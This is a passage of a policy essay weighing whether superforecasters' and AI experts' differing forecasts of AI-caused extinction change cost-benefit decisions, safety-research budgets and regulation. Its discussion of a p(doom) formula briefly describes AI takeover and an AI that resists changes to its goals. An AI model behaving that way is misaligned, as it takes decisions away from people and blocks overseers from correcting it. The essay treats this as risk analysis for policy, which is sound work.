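| $16 trillion | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.047% |

A larger S lowers every measure's break-even probability by the same factor. 3% is still about eight times 0.38%, but different measures now have break-even probabilities between the two. If only present Americans count, the $3 trillion measure passes at 3% but fails at 0.38%, and the $16 trillion measure fails at both. If S is ten times larger, the $3 trillion measure passes at both, and the $16 trillion measure passes only at 3%. If S is 100 times larger, the $16 trillion measure also passes at both.

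S has no obvious upper limit. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the long-run future, argue that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives would probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. If so, S could be so large that almost any measure with some effect would pass even at p = 0.38%, and the disagreement about p would hardly matter. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that God exists.

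Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base their policy on this valuation. Many citizens reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The valuation would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed underground colonies and train their residents to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and would lose most of its support as a result. Shulman and Thornley therefore call the policy "democratically unacceptable".

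They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which US agencies have had to use for major regulations since the Reagan administration. They think this analysis already justifies many of the best measures against existential risk, and that spending beyond that point would achieve much less because each new measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Governments would still count benefits to future people to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them. The US Department of Justice set a precedent for this when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

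If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, as in Shulman and Thornley's example, this altruism would add little to the case for expensive measures. The government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild. Over ten years that comes to $16.5 billion, about half a percent of the cost of the $3 trillion measure. But willingness to pay could grow. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that almost wiped out humanity, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

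In his comments, Ord disputes both the charge that longtermism demands too much and the idea that governments should wait for public opinion. He argues that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they are born. A moral theory can give future people great weight and still limit what governments may demand of present people. Some people also think extinction is especially bad because it would break a chain of generations stretching back into the past, a view that doesn't depend on a vast future population. Ord's own long-term target for spending on existential risk is only about 1% of world output.

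He also thinks "democratically unacceptable" does not distinguish policies that could not win support from policies that would be wrong to adopt. Voters elect leaders partly to use their judgment, and people now admire politicians who acted ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley answered that longtermists are free to persuade the public, but that imposing heavy burdens for small reductions in risk would be wrong for a government as well as impractical. He agreed that a small, inefficient safety programme would not be undemocratic.

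Ord is right that a high value for future generations need not lead to extreme policies. But the break-even formula needs a figure for S, and Thornley points out that the more moderate arguments don't establish how much risk a measure must remove for each billion dollars it costs. Until someone supplies a figure for S, a government can start with the value of present lives and then check whether a larger S would change the answer. It wouldn't for a cheap measure that already passes at 0.38%, but it could for the $3 trillion measure. That decision would then depend as much on how far the public cares about people who don't yet exist as on the forecasts.

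## Can the tournament's numbers be used in a decision as they stand?

The break-even formula uses the risk that a particular measure could reduce. The tournament's participants estimated a broader risk, the chance that any AI, built by anyone, causes human extinction by 2100, given everything they expected people to do about it. Karger and colleagues had warned beforehand that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk".

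Before using 0.38% or 3%, a decision-maker has to adjust for the period in which the measure works, whether powerful AI arrives at all, the precautions the forecasters already assumed, and the share of the risk that the measure can affect. Some of these adjustments widen the gap between the groups and others narrow it.

### The period in which a measure works

Suppose a government pays for close monitoring of AI systems that will be obsolete by 2030. The monitoring can't prevent an extinction in 2080, so only the risk up to 2030 matters. At nearer dates, the ratio between the groups' medians is much larger (about 8 for 2100, 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030), but the difference in percentage points is smaller (2.62, 1.07 and 0.02, respectively).

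The table shows the expected loss to the United States up to each date, again valuing each present American's life at $10 million.

| Period | At the superforecasters' median | At the AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | $3.4 billion | $680 billion |
| To 2050 | $1 trillion | $37 trillion |
| To 2100 | $13 trillion | $102 trillion |

A measure costing $10 billion looked easy to justify on the risk to 2100, because it had to remove only 0.08% of that risk even on the superforecasters' estimate. If it works only until 2030, it isn't worth its cost on their estimate even if it removes all the risk up to then. On the experts' estimate, it is still worth its cost if it removes about 1.5% of that risk, so the decision now depends on whose estimate is used.

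The relevant date is when a measure has its effect, which may be long after someone adopts it. Research finished in 2028 could still help people control AI in 2080. For a measure that affected only the risk after 2050, the experts' estimate would be only about five times the superforecasters', going by the differences between the medians.

The factor of 200 is also unreliable. The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, and few people have practice with probabilities that small. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters' first answers for 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. A reader of Hadshar's post points out that the general public's median for existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the wording of the question changed. Among the participants who best predicted other people's answers, the experts'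 median for 2030 was only three times the superforecasters', although that group included just five experts. The two groups probably disagree more about the near future, but it would be unwise to let a decision depend on whether the factor is 20 or 200.

The estimates for nearer years are also the most outdated. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, according to Hadshar's post on AI timelines with the institute. The 80% chance and median date of 2047 that superforecasters gave in 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance by that year. Anyone who uses the 2022 estimate for 2030 or 2050 is relying on a timetable that superforecasters have since shortened.

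### Whether powerful AI arrives

A forecaster can reach 0.38% by thinking that powerful AI probably won't come, or by thinking that it will come and be fairly safe. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do once it exists. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate the two with a formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the chosen period.
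- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over, making the most important decisions without people being able to interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI which starts with good goals cannot be corrected when those goals later turn out to be wrong.

The first half of the sum covers an AI whose goals are wrong from the start, and the second half covers one that goes wrong later, for example because its actions have side effects that build up unnoticed and it resists any change to its goals.

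Growiec and Prettner assign values to the four probabilities in several scenarios, each roughly reproducing an estimate by a well-known person or group. The last column here is calculated from their values with p₁ set to 1.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 94% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
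| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| Unfriendly AI Never Gets Built | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The superforecasters' row, "Nothing Ever Changes", has two parts, 0.2% and 0.18%, which add up to a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI. If advanced AI is certain to arrive, that risk rises fivefold to 1.9%, not far below the experts' 3%.

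However, these values were chosen by Growiec and Prettner, not by the superforecasters. They know of no survey in which experts estimated the four probabilities, and they ask readers not to attribute the values to the people whose totals the values match. Many other combinations give 0.38%. If p₁ were 0.8, the risk after arrival would be just under 0.5%, and if p₁ were 0.02, it would be 19%. "Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" have almost the same total, but the risk after arrival is nearly twice as high in "Radically Agnostic".

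The formula also fits the tournament's question imperfectly. In the formula, doom includes the permanent disempowerment of people who stay alive, and a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals always leads to doom. A superforecaster who considered such a takeover plausible but thought that an AI would struggle to kill people in remote places could not include that second belief in the formula.

The tournament produced some forecasts of arrival that can replace the invented 0.2. According to Hadshar's post on timelines, the median superforecaster gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 87%. If extinction from AI requires AGI in this sense, dividing by these figures raises the extinction forecasts to about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for experts. The experts' forecast is still almost seven times the superforecasters'. Only about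 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so even this modest change is uncertain.

The survey after the tournament used a stricter definition of AGI, based on replacing human labour. Superforecasters gave AGI in this sense a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. The institute also asked about the world economy growing by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. Hadshar gives the median extinction forecasts assuming each of these happens.

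| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if growth exceeds 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if growth exceeds 15% by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The ratio falls in every row, and the two groups' answers for 2200 are fairly close, so much of their disagreement about 2100 may be over how quickly danger follows powerful AI. Their different forecasts of AGI by 2070 (20% against 13%) account for a factor of only about 1.5, and their different estimates of the risk after it arrives account for the other factor of six.

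The wording of the survey question makes these figures less reliable. As Hadshar quotes it, the question asked people to assume AGI and then give the probability of "human extinction", without saying that AI had to cause it. Some respondents may have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament itself, the median superforecaster put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same as the figure in the table, so their estimate of AI risk could have risen less than it seems.

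With that caution, someone who thinks AGI more likely than the forecasters did in 2022 can use the survey to update both groups' risk estimates. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by 2070, and the experts' imply about 1%. A decision-maker who gives AGI by 2070 a 60% chance would get an overall risk of 0.64% from the superforecasters' figures and 4% from the experts'. The $3 trillion measure, with its break-even probability of 0.88%, still passes on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'. It would pass on both only if AGI by 2070 were at least 87% likely.

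Which number to use also depends on whether a policy costs money even if powerful AI never arrives. Government spending on research now does, so the overall risk is the right number for that decision. A law could instead impose costs only on developers whose systems reach some very high level of ability. If nobody builds such a system, the law prevents nothing and costs almost nothing. The probability of arrival then multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so it cancels out of the comparison. A low probability of arrival is therefore not an objection to this law, and the right number is the risk given arrival.

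The word "arrival" needs care, because the estimates vary so much with the definition and method. Superforecasters gave economic growth above 15% only a 3.75% chance by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put the superforecasters' forecasts of costs, spending and technical progress into a model from the research group Epoch AI, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by the same date. The experts' figures were 16% when the institute asked them directly and 65% from the model. The difference is partly because the model does not define transformative AI by economic growth, but it also seems likely that the forecasters' beliefs were inconsistent with each other.

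### Precautions the forecasters already counted on

The tournament's participants estimated the risk of extinction given whatever governments, companies and researchers would do to prevent it. Some of the low estimates relied on such efforts. According to one team's page, quoted by Hadshar, its optimists mostly expected "regulation and control" to develop if AI became a risk, while its pessimists apparently didn't think regulation was possible. On another page, a forecaster imagined laws that would push researchers in safer directions, and on a third, someone asserted that "A human will always be kept in the loop".

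If a forecaster's estimate of the risk is low partly because they expect regulation, it is circular to use that estimate to argue that governments needn't regulate. Rejecting regulation would remove one of the reasons the estimate is low. A town would make the same mistake if it closed its fire station because few people there died in fires.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let p₀ be the risk without the measure, r the fraction of it that the measure removes, and a the chance, in the forecaster's opinion, that someone will adopt the measure anyway. The forecast p is then an average of the risk with the measure and the risk without it:

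p = p₀ × (1 − a × r), so p₀ = p / (1 − a × r)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% is 90% sure that governments will regulate and expects regulation to remove 80% of the risk. Without regulation, this person's estimate would be 1.36%, and regulation would lower it by 1.09 percentage points. An AI expert at 3% might give regulation a 20% chance and expect it to remove 30% of the risk. The expert's estimate without regulation would be 3.19%, and regulation would lower it by 0.96 points. The superforecaster would then have slightly more reason than the expert to want regulation, even though the superforecaster's overall estimate is about one-eighth as large.

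The correction can also be negligible. A superforecaster who is optimistic mainly because killing everyone is extremely hard may expect little from regulation. If they see a 50% chance of regulation that removes 10% of the risk, correcting for it raises their estimate from 0.38% to 0.40%. Expected regulation could explain the entire gap only if the superforecasters were at least 87% sure of it and expected it to remove at least 87% of the risk, even assuming the experts expected none. Few people are likely to be that confident about both, so this adjustment more likely narrows the gap than closes it.

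The experts' number needs the same scrutiny. If it is high because they expect governments to fail to act, a government reading the forecast can still decide to act. But if they think regulation would not work even if governments tried, their high estimate is no argument for regulation. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the institute's 2023 follow-up, one of the main disagreements between sceptics and the concerned group was over how well society would respond to dangerous AI. The two numbers may therefore be based on different assumptions about precautions.

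Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, thinks this problem makes probabilities of AI catastrophe useless for policy. He argues that it is reasonably clear what businesses would do about climate change if nobody tried to cut emissions. He sees no natural way to picture a world without AI safety work, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

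He is right that such a world is hard to imagine, but a decision doesn't require imagining it. A government considering a licensing law needs to compare the world with the law to the world without it, leaving in place whatever companies would do for their own reasons. But nobody asked the tournament's forecasters for this comparison.

Forecasters can be asked to estimate a risk both with and without a given safeguard. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked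 how the risk would change under different safeguards. A policymaker can use these separate answers to see the estimated effect of a safeguard without guessing how much protection the forecasters had already assumed.

### How much of the risk one decision can reach

The two numbers cover every AI system built before 2100. A single company or country controls only some of those systems. If a fifth of the risk comes from one company's systems, the risk it can reduce directly is 0.076% by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.6% by the experts'. The ratio between the two estimates stays the same as long as both groups agree on the company's share.

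A precaution can be worth taking even if the company taking it accounts for only a small share of the risk, because the cost may be smaller too. Suppose the whole industry takes the $3 trillion measure, which removes 10% of the total risk. If the company with a fifth of the risk takes it alone at a fifth of the cost, it pays $600 billion to remove 2% of the total. The break-even probability is still 0.88%, so whether the precaution is worth its cost still depends on which of the two forecasts is used.

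The result changes if the risk moves elsewhere, for example because customers and researchers leave for less careful rivals who then build the same systems. If four-fifths of the risk the company avoids reappears in this way, the break-even probability rises to 4.4%, and the precaution is not justified at either estimate. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that even if the United States solved the problem of competition among its own developers, the effort would fail without cooperation from China and others. A precaution can also reduce risk elsewhere, since other countries may copy a good law and rival companies may adopt a cheap safety technique.

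People with high risk estimates may expect less from one company acting alone. One tournament team supported its concern by arguing that a single careless developer would be enough to cause disaster. Anyone who believes this has reason to fear AI, but also to doubt that one careful company makes much difference. If superforecasters worry less about the careless developer, they could attribute a larger share of their smaller risk to the leading companies. The two groups would then disagree less about the value of restraint by one leading company than their risk estimates suggest.

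### Catastrophes short of extinction

So far the stake has included only extinction, but a measure that makes extinction less likely would probably also prevent some disasters that leave most people alive. The two groups' forecasts for these disasters are somewhat closer. The AI experts' median for a catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 6.8 times for 2050 and 35 times for 2030. This gap is also wider for nearer dates, but it grows much less than the gap on extinction.

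Subtracting the probability of extinction from the probability of catastrophe leaves roughly a 1.75% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction for the superforecasters and 9% for the experts. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of Americans, it would add about $6 trillion to the expected loss under the superforecasters' estimates and $31 trillion under the experts'. The total expected loss under the experts' estimates would then be seven times that under the superforecasters', compared with eight times when only extinction is counted. If the catastrophe killed half the population, the ratio would be six.

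The ratio changes little, but the higher totals can still affect a decision. At 0.38%, the $3 trillion measure fails when only extinction counts, because removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $1.3 trillion. If the measure also removes a tenth of the risk of lesser catastrophes, it passes at the superforecasters' numbers once the average catastrophe kills more than about 29% of Americans. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires only that at least 10% of people worldwide die. Whether the gap matters for this measure therefore depends on how many people would die in an AI catastrophe that humanity survives, which the participants never estimated.

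## Would spending on safety research change?

A government or foundation worried about AI has to decide whether to fund safety research and how much to spend on it. The gap between 0.38% and 3% could have no effect on whether it funds the research but a large effect on how much it spends, because the first dollars may buy much more safety than later ones.

The most detailed estimate of how much to spend comes from Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) on reducing the risk from AI. Current spending is far lower.

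### What funders spend now

A reliable total for current spending is hard to find, and Jones listed the amount among his open questions in July 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects figures for individual funders. Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its figure for 2024. The total on its website then rose by $177 million in about six months, a rate of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. Together these are roughly half a billion dollars a year, though some of the money may go to other causes.

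That leaves out other foundations, governments and the AI companies' own research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If governments still spend at least as much as philanthropists, the total is probably $1 billion a year or more.

If we value only American lives, at $10 million each, and the probability of extinction is 0.38%, spending $1 billion on safety research is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by at least one part in 13,000. If the probability is 3%, one part in 102,000 is enough. Even if the true total is $5 billion, the research has to reduce the risk by only about one part in 2,600 at the lower probability. Someone who thinks safety research works at all would probably accept that it can do this much.

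Larger budgets require larger reductions in risk. The table shows the relative risk reduction needed if the United States spends the same amount every year for ten years.

| Yearly spending | r needed at 0.38% | r needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | 7.7% | 1% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 24% | 3% |
| $1.55 trillion (5% of GDP) | 120% (impossible) | 15% |

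Jones called the $100 billion budget "straightforward to justify" in August 2025. That is true at the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk, if the programme removes a hundredth of the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the programme would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk to be equally justified, which is a much stronger assumption about research that nobody has done yet.

### A package that mostly isn't about AI

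Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending to guard against catastrophes. They project that their package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with most of the money going to pandemic defences. AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion of that, or $1 billion a year.

They expect the whole package to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more over the decade. They support this by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in everything we are uncertain about, and they claim the package would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, that benefit is worth $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test.

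Their background estimate of AI risk is Toby Ord's 10% over a century, which is for existential catastrophe and is much higher than either tournament median. If the superforecasters are right, preventing extinction by AI could not reduce risk by the full 0.1 percentage points, because their median for the whole period to 2050 is 0.03%. Preventing AI disasters that kill billions but leave survivors would add something to the reduction.

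The package would probably still pass, since most of it doesn't depend on AI. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the pandemic measures are worthwhile even if they only prevent pandemics about as bad as Covid. Such a pandemic costs the United States around $16 trillion and has happened about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. The AI spending is the same amount as in the first row of the table, and it passes easily at both probabilities if the research is at all useful.

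So the gap gives little reason to reject Shulman and Thornley's proposal for AI. But their $10 billion is a rough allowance within a larger budget, and they don't calculate how much more spending would be worthwhile.

### How Jones gets from a risk to a budget

Jones begins with Covid, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, to which the United States responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. He argues that the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice could make sense. He admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

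He then uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000), or around 5% of GDP a year if the danger comes within two decades. The same calculation gives $38,000 per person for a 0.38% risk and $300,000 for a 3% risk, or about 4.4% and 35% of GDP a year when spread over ten years.

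These amounts are ceilings, because they assume that the money removes the entire risk. A programme that removes only a small part of the risk justifies less spending. The same caution applies to Growiec and Prettner's finding that a planner acting for humanity would pay high amounts to prevent extinction even when the risk is low. They also conclude that the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if spending can't reduce the risk to zero.

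Jones's model allows for spending that only partly works. It describes how the extinction risk, δ, falls as spending, x, rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, however large the budget. He assumes half.
- x is spending as a share of everything the economy produces over a period of T years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. He assumes ten years.
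- α sets how quickly the risk falls. Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, using α = −T × ln(1 − ξ). He assumes that ξ is also half, which makes α about 6.9.

At the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending one year's GDP removes half of that portion, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

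People in the model give up consumption during the period to improve their chance of living afterwards. The best budget is the one at which giving up another dollar costs as much as the extra safety is worth:

e^(αx) = αφδ₀ × βV / u′(c)

V is the value of the life people have left, and β discounts it by about 1% a year. u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, which rises as people give up more of their consumption. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, θ, which Jones sets at 2. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones lowers this to roughly 120 times by discounting and by accounting for the fewer years a 40-year-old will have left at the end of the period.

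Jones published solutions for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Solving his equation with the same baseline values reproduces all three and gives the figures for the tournament's medians.

| Risk without spending | Best spending each year for ten years | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (calculated) | 5.3% of GDP | 0.32% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.20% |
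| 3% (calculated) | 27% of GDP | 1.7% |

In this model, spending on safety research is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.24%. Both tournament medians are higher than that, so the gap between them doesn't change the decision to spend, though it changes the best budget by a factor of five.

That conclusion is not very robust, even within the model. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise to 0.59%. The best budget would then be zero if the probability of extinction were 0.38%, and about 18% of GDP a year if it were 3%.

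Jones accounted for this uncertainty by running 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the share of it that spending can remove, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. When the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of simulations, mostly because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. Even a high risk of extinction doesn't justify spending that achieves too little, and raising the maximum risk to 10% still left the best budget at zero in 13% of simulations.

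### Do the units match?

Jones's results are hard to reconcile with the value of life he uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. Jones treats consumption and GDP as the same thing in the model, so the benefit is only a quarter of the cost. By his figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth just 0.6 years of GDP.

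The same problem appears with the superforecasters' estimate. The calculated budget of 5.3% of GDP a year is more than the 4.4% that people would pay to eliminate the entire risk, even though spending in the model can remove at most half of it.

The reason seems to be a mismatch in units of time. In a footnote, Jones explains that a year's GDP counts as x = 1/T, since a period is T years long. One unit of x is therefore ten years of output. But he enters the value of life in years of consumption, without converting it into ten-year units. Dividing by T to convert it reduces the value of life in the equation from about 120 to about 12.

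A dollar calculation without the equation leads to the same conclusion. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per American, and at Jones's baseline, spending it reduces each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar spent, which does the most good, returns only about 40 cents in benefits.

With the value of life divided by T, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The best budget is zero at the superforecasters' 0.38% and about 2.7% of GDP a year at the experts' 3%, so the choice of forecast changes the decision. The best budget is also zero at Jones's own baseline of 1%. Giving weight to future people strengthens the case for spending, but perhaps not enough to justify it at 0.38%. In one variation, Jones adds a future population the size of the present one and values each of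 its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. That triples the stake and, with the value of life still divided by T, lowers the break-even risk to about 0.8%, which is still about twice the superforecasters' estimate.

This calculation doesn't establish that Jones made an error, because his answers make sense on another reading. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, writes baseline spending as 0.16 × $86,000, or 16% of one year's income. If the United States spends that sum once, rather than every year for ten years, it pays 0.16 years of GDP for a benefit worth 0.4. Spread over a decade, the best budget would be about 0.5% of GDP a year if the risk is 0.38%, and 2.7% if the risk is 3%, so both estimates would again favour spending. But this reading requires the spending to be ten times as effective as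 Jones describes, with a tenth of a year's GDP removing half of the removable risk.

The disagreement over units therefore depends on how effective the spending is. If half the risk is removable and a life is worth 120 years of consumption, spending a year's GDP has to eliminate about 42% of the removable risk for the first dollar to be worth spending at a 3% extinction risk, and almost 99% at a 0.38% risk. Jones assumes 50%, which is between the two.

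Neither Lashkari nor the economist Chevalier (2025) raises the question of units. In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the paper, Chevalier calls Jones's core conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible". Jones used the same equations in his August 2025 slides, and he still writes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. He repeated the figure in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

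The periods also differ, since Jones assumes the risk arrives within about a decade, while the tournament's 0.38% and 3% cover everything up to 2100. A fairer comparison might use the tournament's medians for 2050, 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for experts, with the longest period Jones considers, 20 years. The next table shows the best yearly budget for each combination of risk and period, with his other baseline assumptions unchanged.

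| Calculation | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation, risk to 2100, T = 10 | 5.3% of GDP | 27% of GDP |
| Value of life divided by T, risk to 2100, T = 10 | 0 | 2.7% of GDP |
| Jones's equation, risk to 2050, T = 20 | 0 | 11% of GDP |
| Value of life divided by T, risk to 2050, T = 20 | 0 | 0 |

Even if Jones's units are right, matching the dates is enough to make the spending decision differ between the two groups. If the units also need converting, both groups would again make the same decision, but it would be to spend nothing. It would therefore be unwise to cite the model as showing that economy-wide spending is justified whichever group is right.

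### How much do people actually pay to avoid extinction?

Chevalier objects to the monetary value placed on a life. Regulators derive it from risks to individuals, and she doubts that people would pay the same amount per life to prevent everyone dying at once. She looks at spending on defense against asteroids, which could also cause extinction and threaten every country.

She roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that included deflecting a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test. She guesses that the programme halved the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years, a reduction of about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

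Cutting the value of life tenfold has the same effect on Jones's equation as dividing by ten to adjust the units. With either change alone, optimal spending would be zero at the superforecasters' 0.38% risk and 2.7% of GDP a year at the experts' 3%. If both changes were right, the risk would have to exceed about 24% to justify any spending, which is far above either group's estimate.

But the asteroid defence budget is better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should, because a low budget doesn't show that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the cost to others. Both problems could be worse for AI, where the probability is in dispute and a country can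 profit by ignoring the danger.

### The first billion and the last

A budget of 1% of GDP would be hard to spend on research alone. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI is developed. A programme on Jones's scale would probably have to pay for slower or more restricted development as well as research.

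The model is also unreliable for small budgets. Jones asks what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, then draws a smooth curve from there back to zero. On that curve, the first $1 billion removes about 1/90,000 of the total risk. That would be just enough to justify the spending if the risk is 3%, but far from enough if it is 0.38%.

The first billion could easily do better than that. Funders can choose the most promising projects first, and a small field may have basic questions that a few good researchers could answer. Jones's curve leaves out this advantage. It is almost straight near the start, so it treats the hundredth billion as nearly as productive as the first.

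Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in total spending, starting from $1 billion, removes another 1% of the original risk. These returns are invented, but the way they diminish seems more realistic for research. The best total budget is then about $56 billion at the superforecasters' 0.38% and $440 billion at the AI experts' 3%. Both groups would support the first $56 billion, only the experts would support the next $384 billion, and neither would spend more. With returns of this shape, the best budget is proportional to the probability, so an eightfold gap in the forecasts produces an eightfold gap in spending.

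A budget of $56 billion over ten years is $5.6 billion a year, several times the rough estimate of current spending. If returns are close to this, even someone who trusts the superforecasters should want the field to grow. But if each tenfold increase in spending removes only a hundredth of a percent of the risk, the best budget at the superforecasters' 0.38% is about $560 million over the ten years, and current spending is already too high.

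Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Canada has about 40 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million and the probability of extinction is 0.38%, a year of one project is worth funding if it removes one nine-millionth of the risk. If the probability is 3%, it has to remove about one 73-millionth. Nobody can estimate effects that small, so the probability is little help in choosing between grants. A funder would do better to ask whether the research is sound, whether anyone will use it, and whether it could make dangerous systems easier to build.

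### When the budget is fixed

So far the test has been whether the benefit exceeds the cost. A foundation with a fixed budget has a harder test, because money it spends on AI safety can't go to something else. It should compare the two uses, and then the gap between superforecasters and experts can change its decision even when the research is cheap.

Suppose a foundation expects $1 billion of safety research to remove 0.01% of the extinction risk, and it counts all eight billion people alive today equally. The research would prevent about 3,000 expected deaths at $330,000 each under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or 24,000 at about $42,000 each under the experts' estimate of 3%. If the foundation could save lives elsewhere for $100,000 each, it should fund the research only under the experts' estimate. If it could save them for $10,000 each, it should choose the alternative under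 both estimates, unless it also gives weight to future generations.

The superforecasters' lower estimate for AI is a weaker reason to move money from AI to other extinction risks, because they rated those risks even lower. A foundation that trusts the superforecasters and cares mainly about preventing extinction should still favour AI, unless it thinks a dollar would reduce the other risks by a much larger fraction.

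## Would the rules for AI developers change?

Governments can also try to reduce the risk by regulating the companies that build AI. The options range from requiring incident reports and published safety plans, to requiring outside audits and licences for the largest training runs, to limiting computing power or the open release of models. Developers and their customers bear most of the burden, including the loss of any useful products that the rules delay or prevent.

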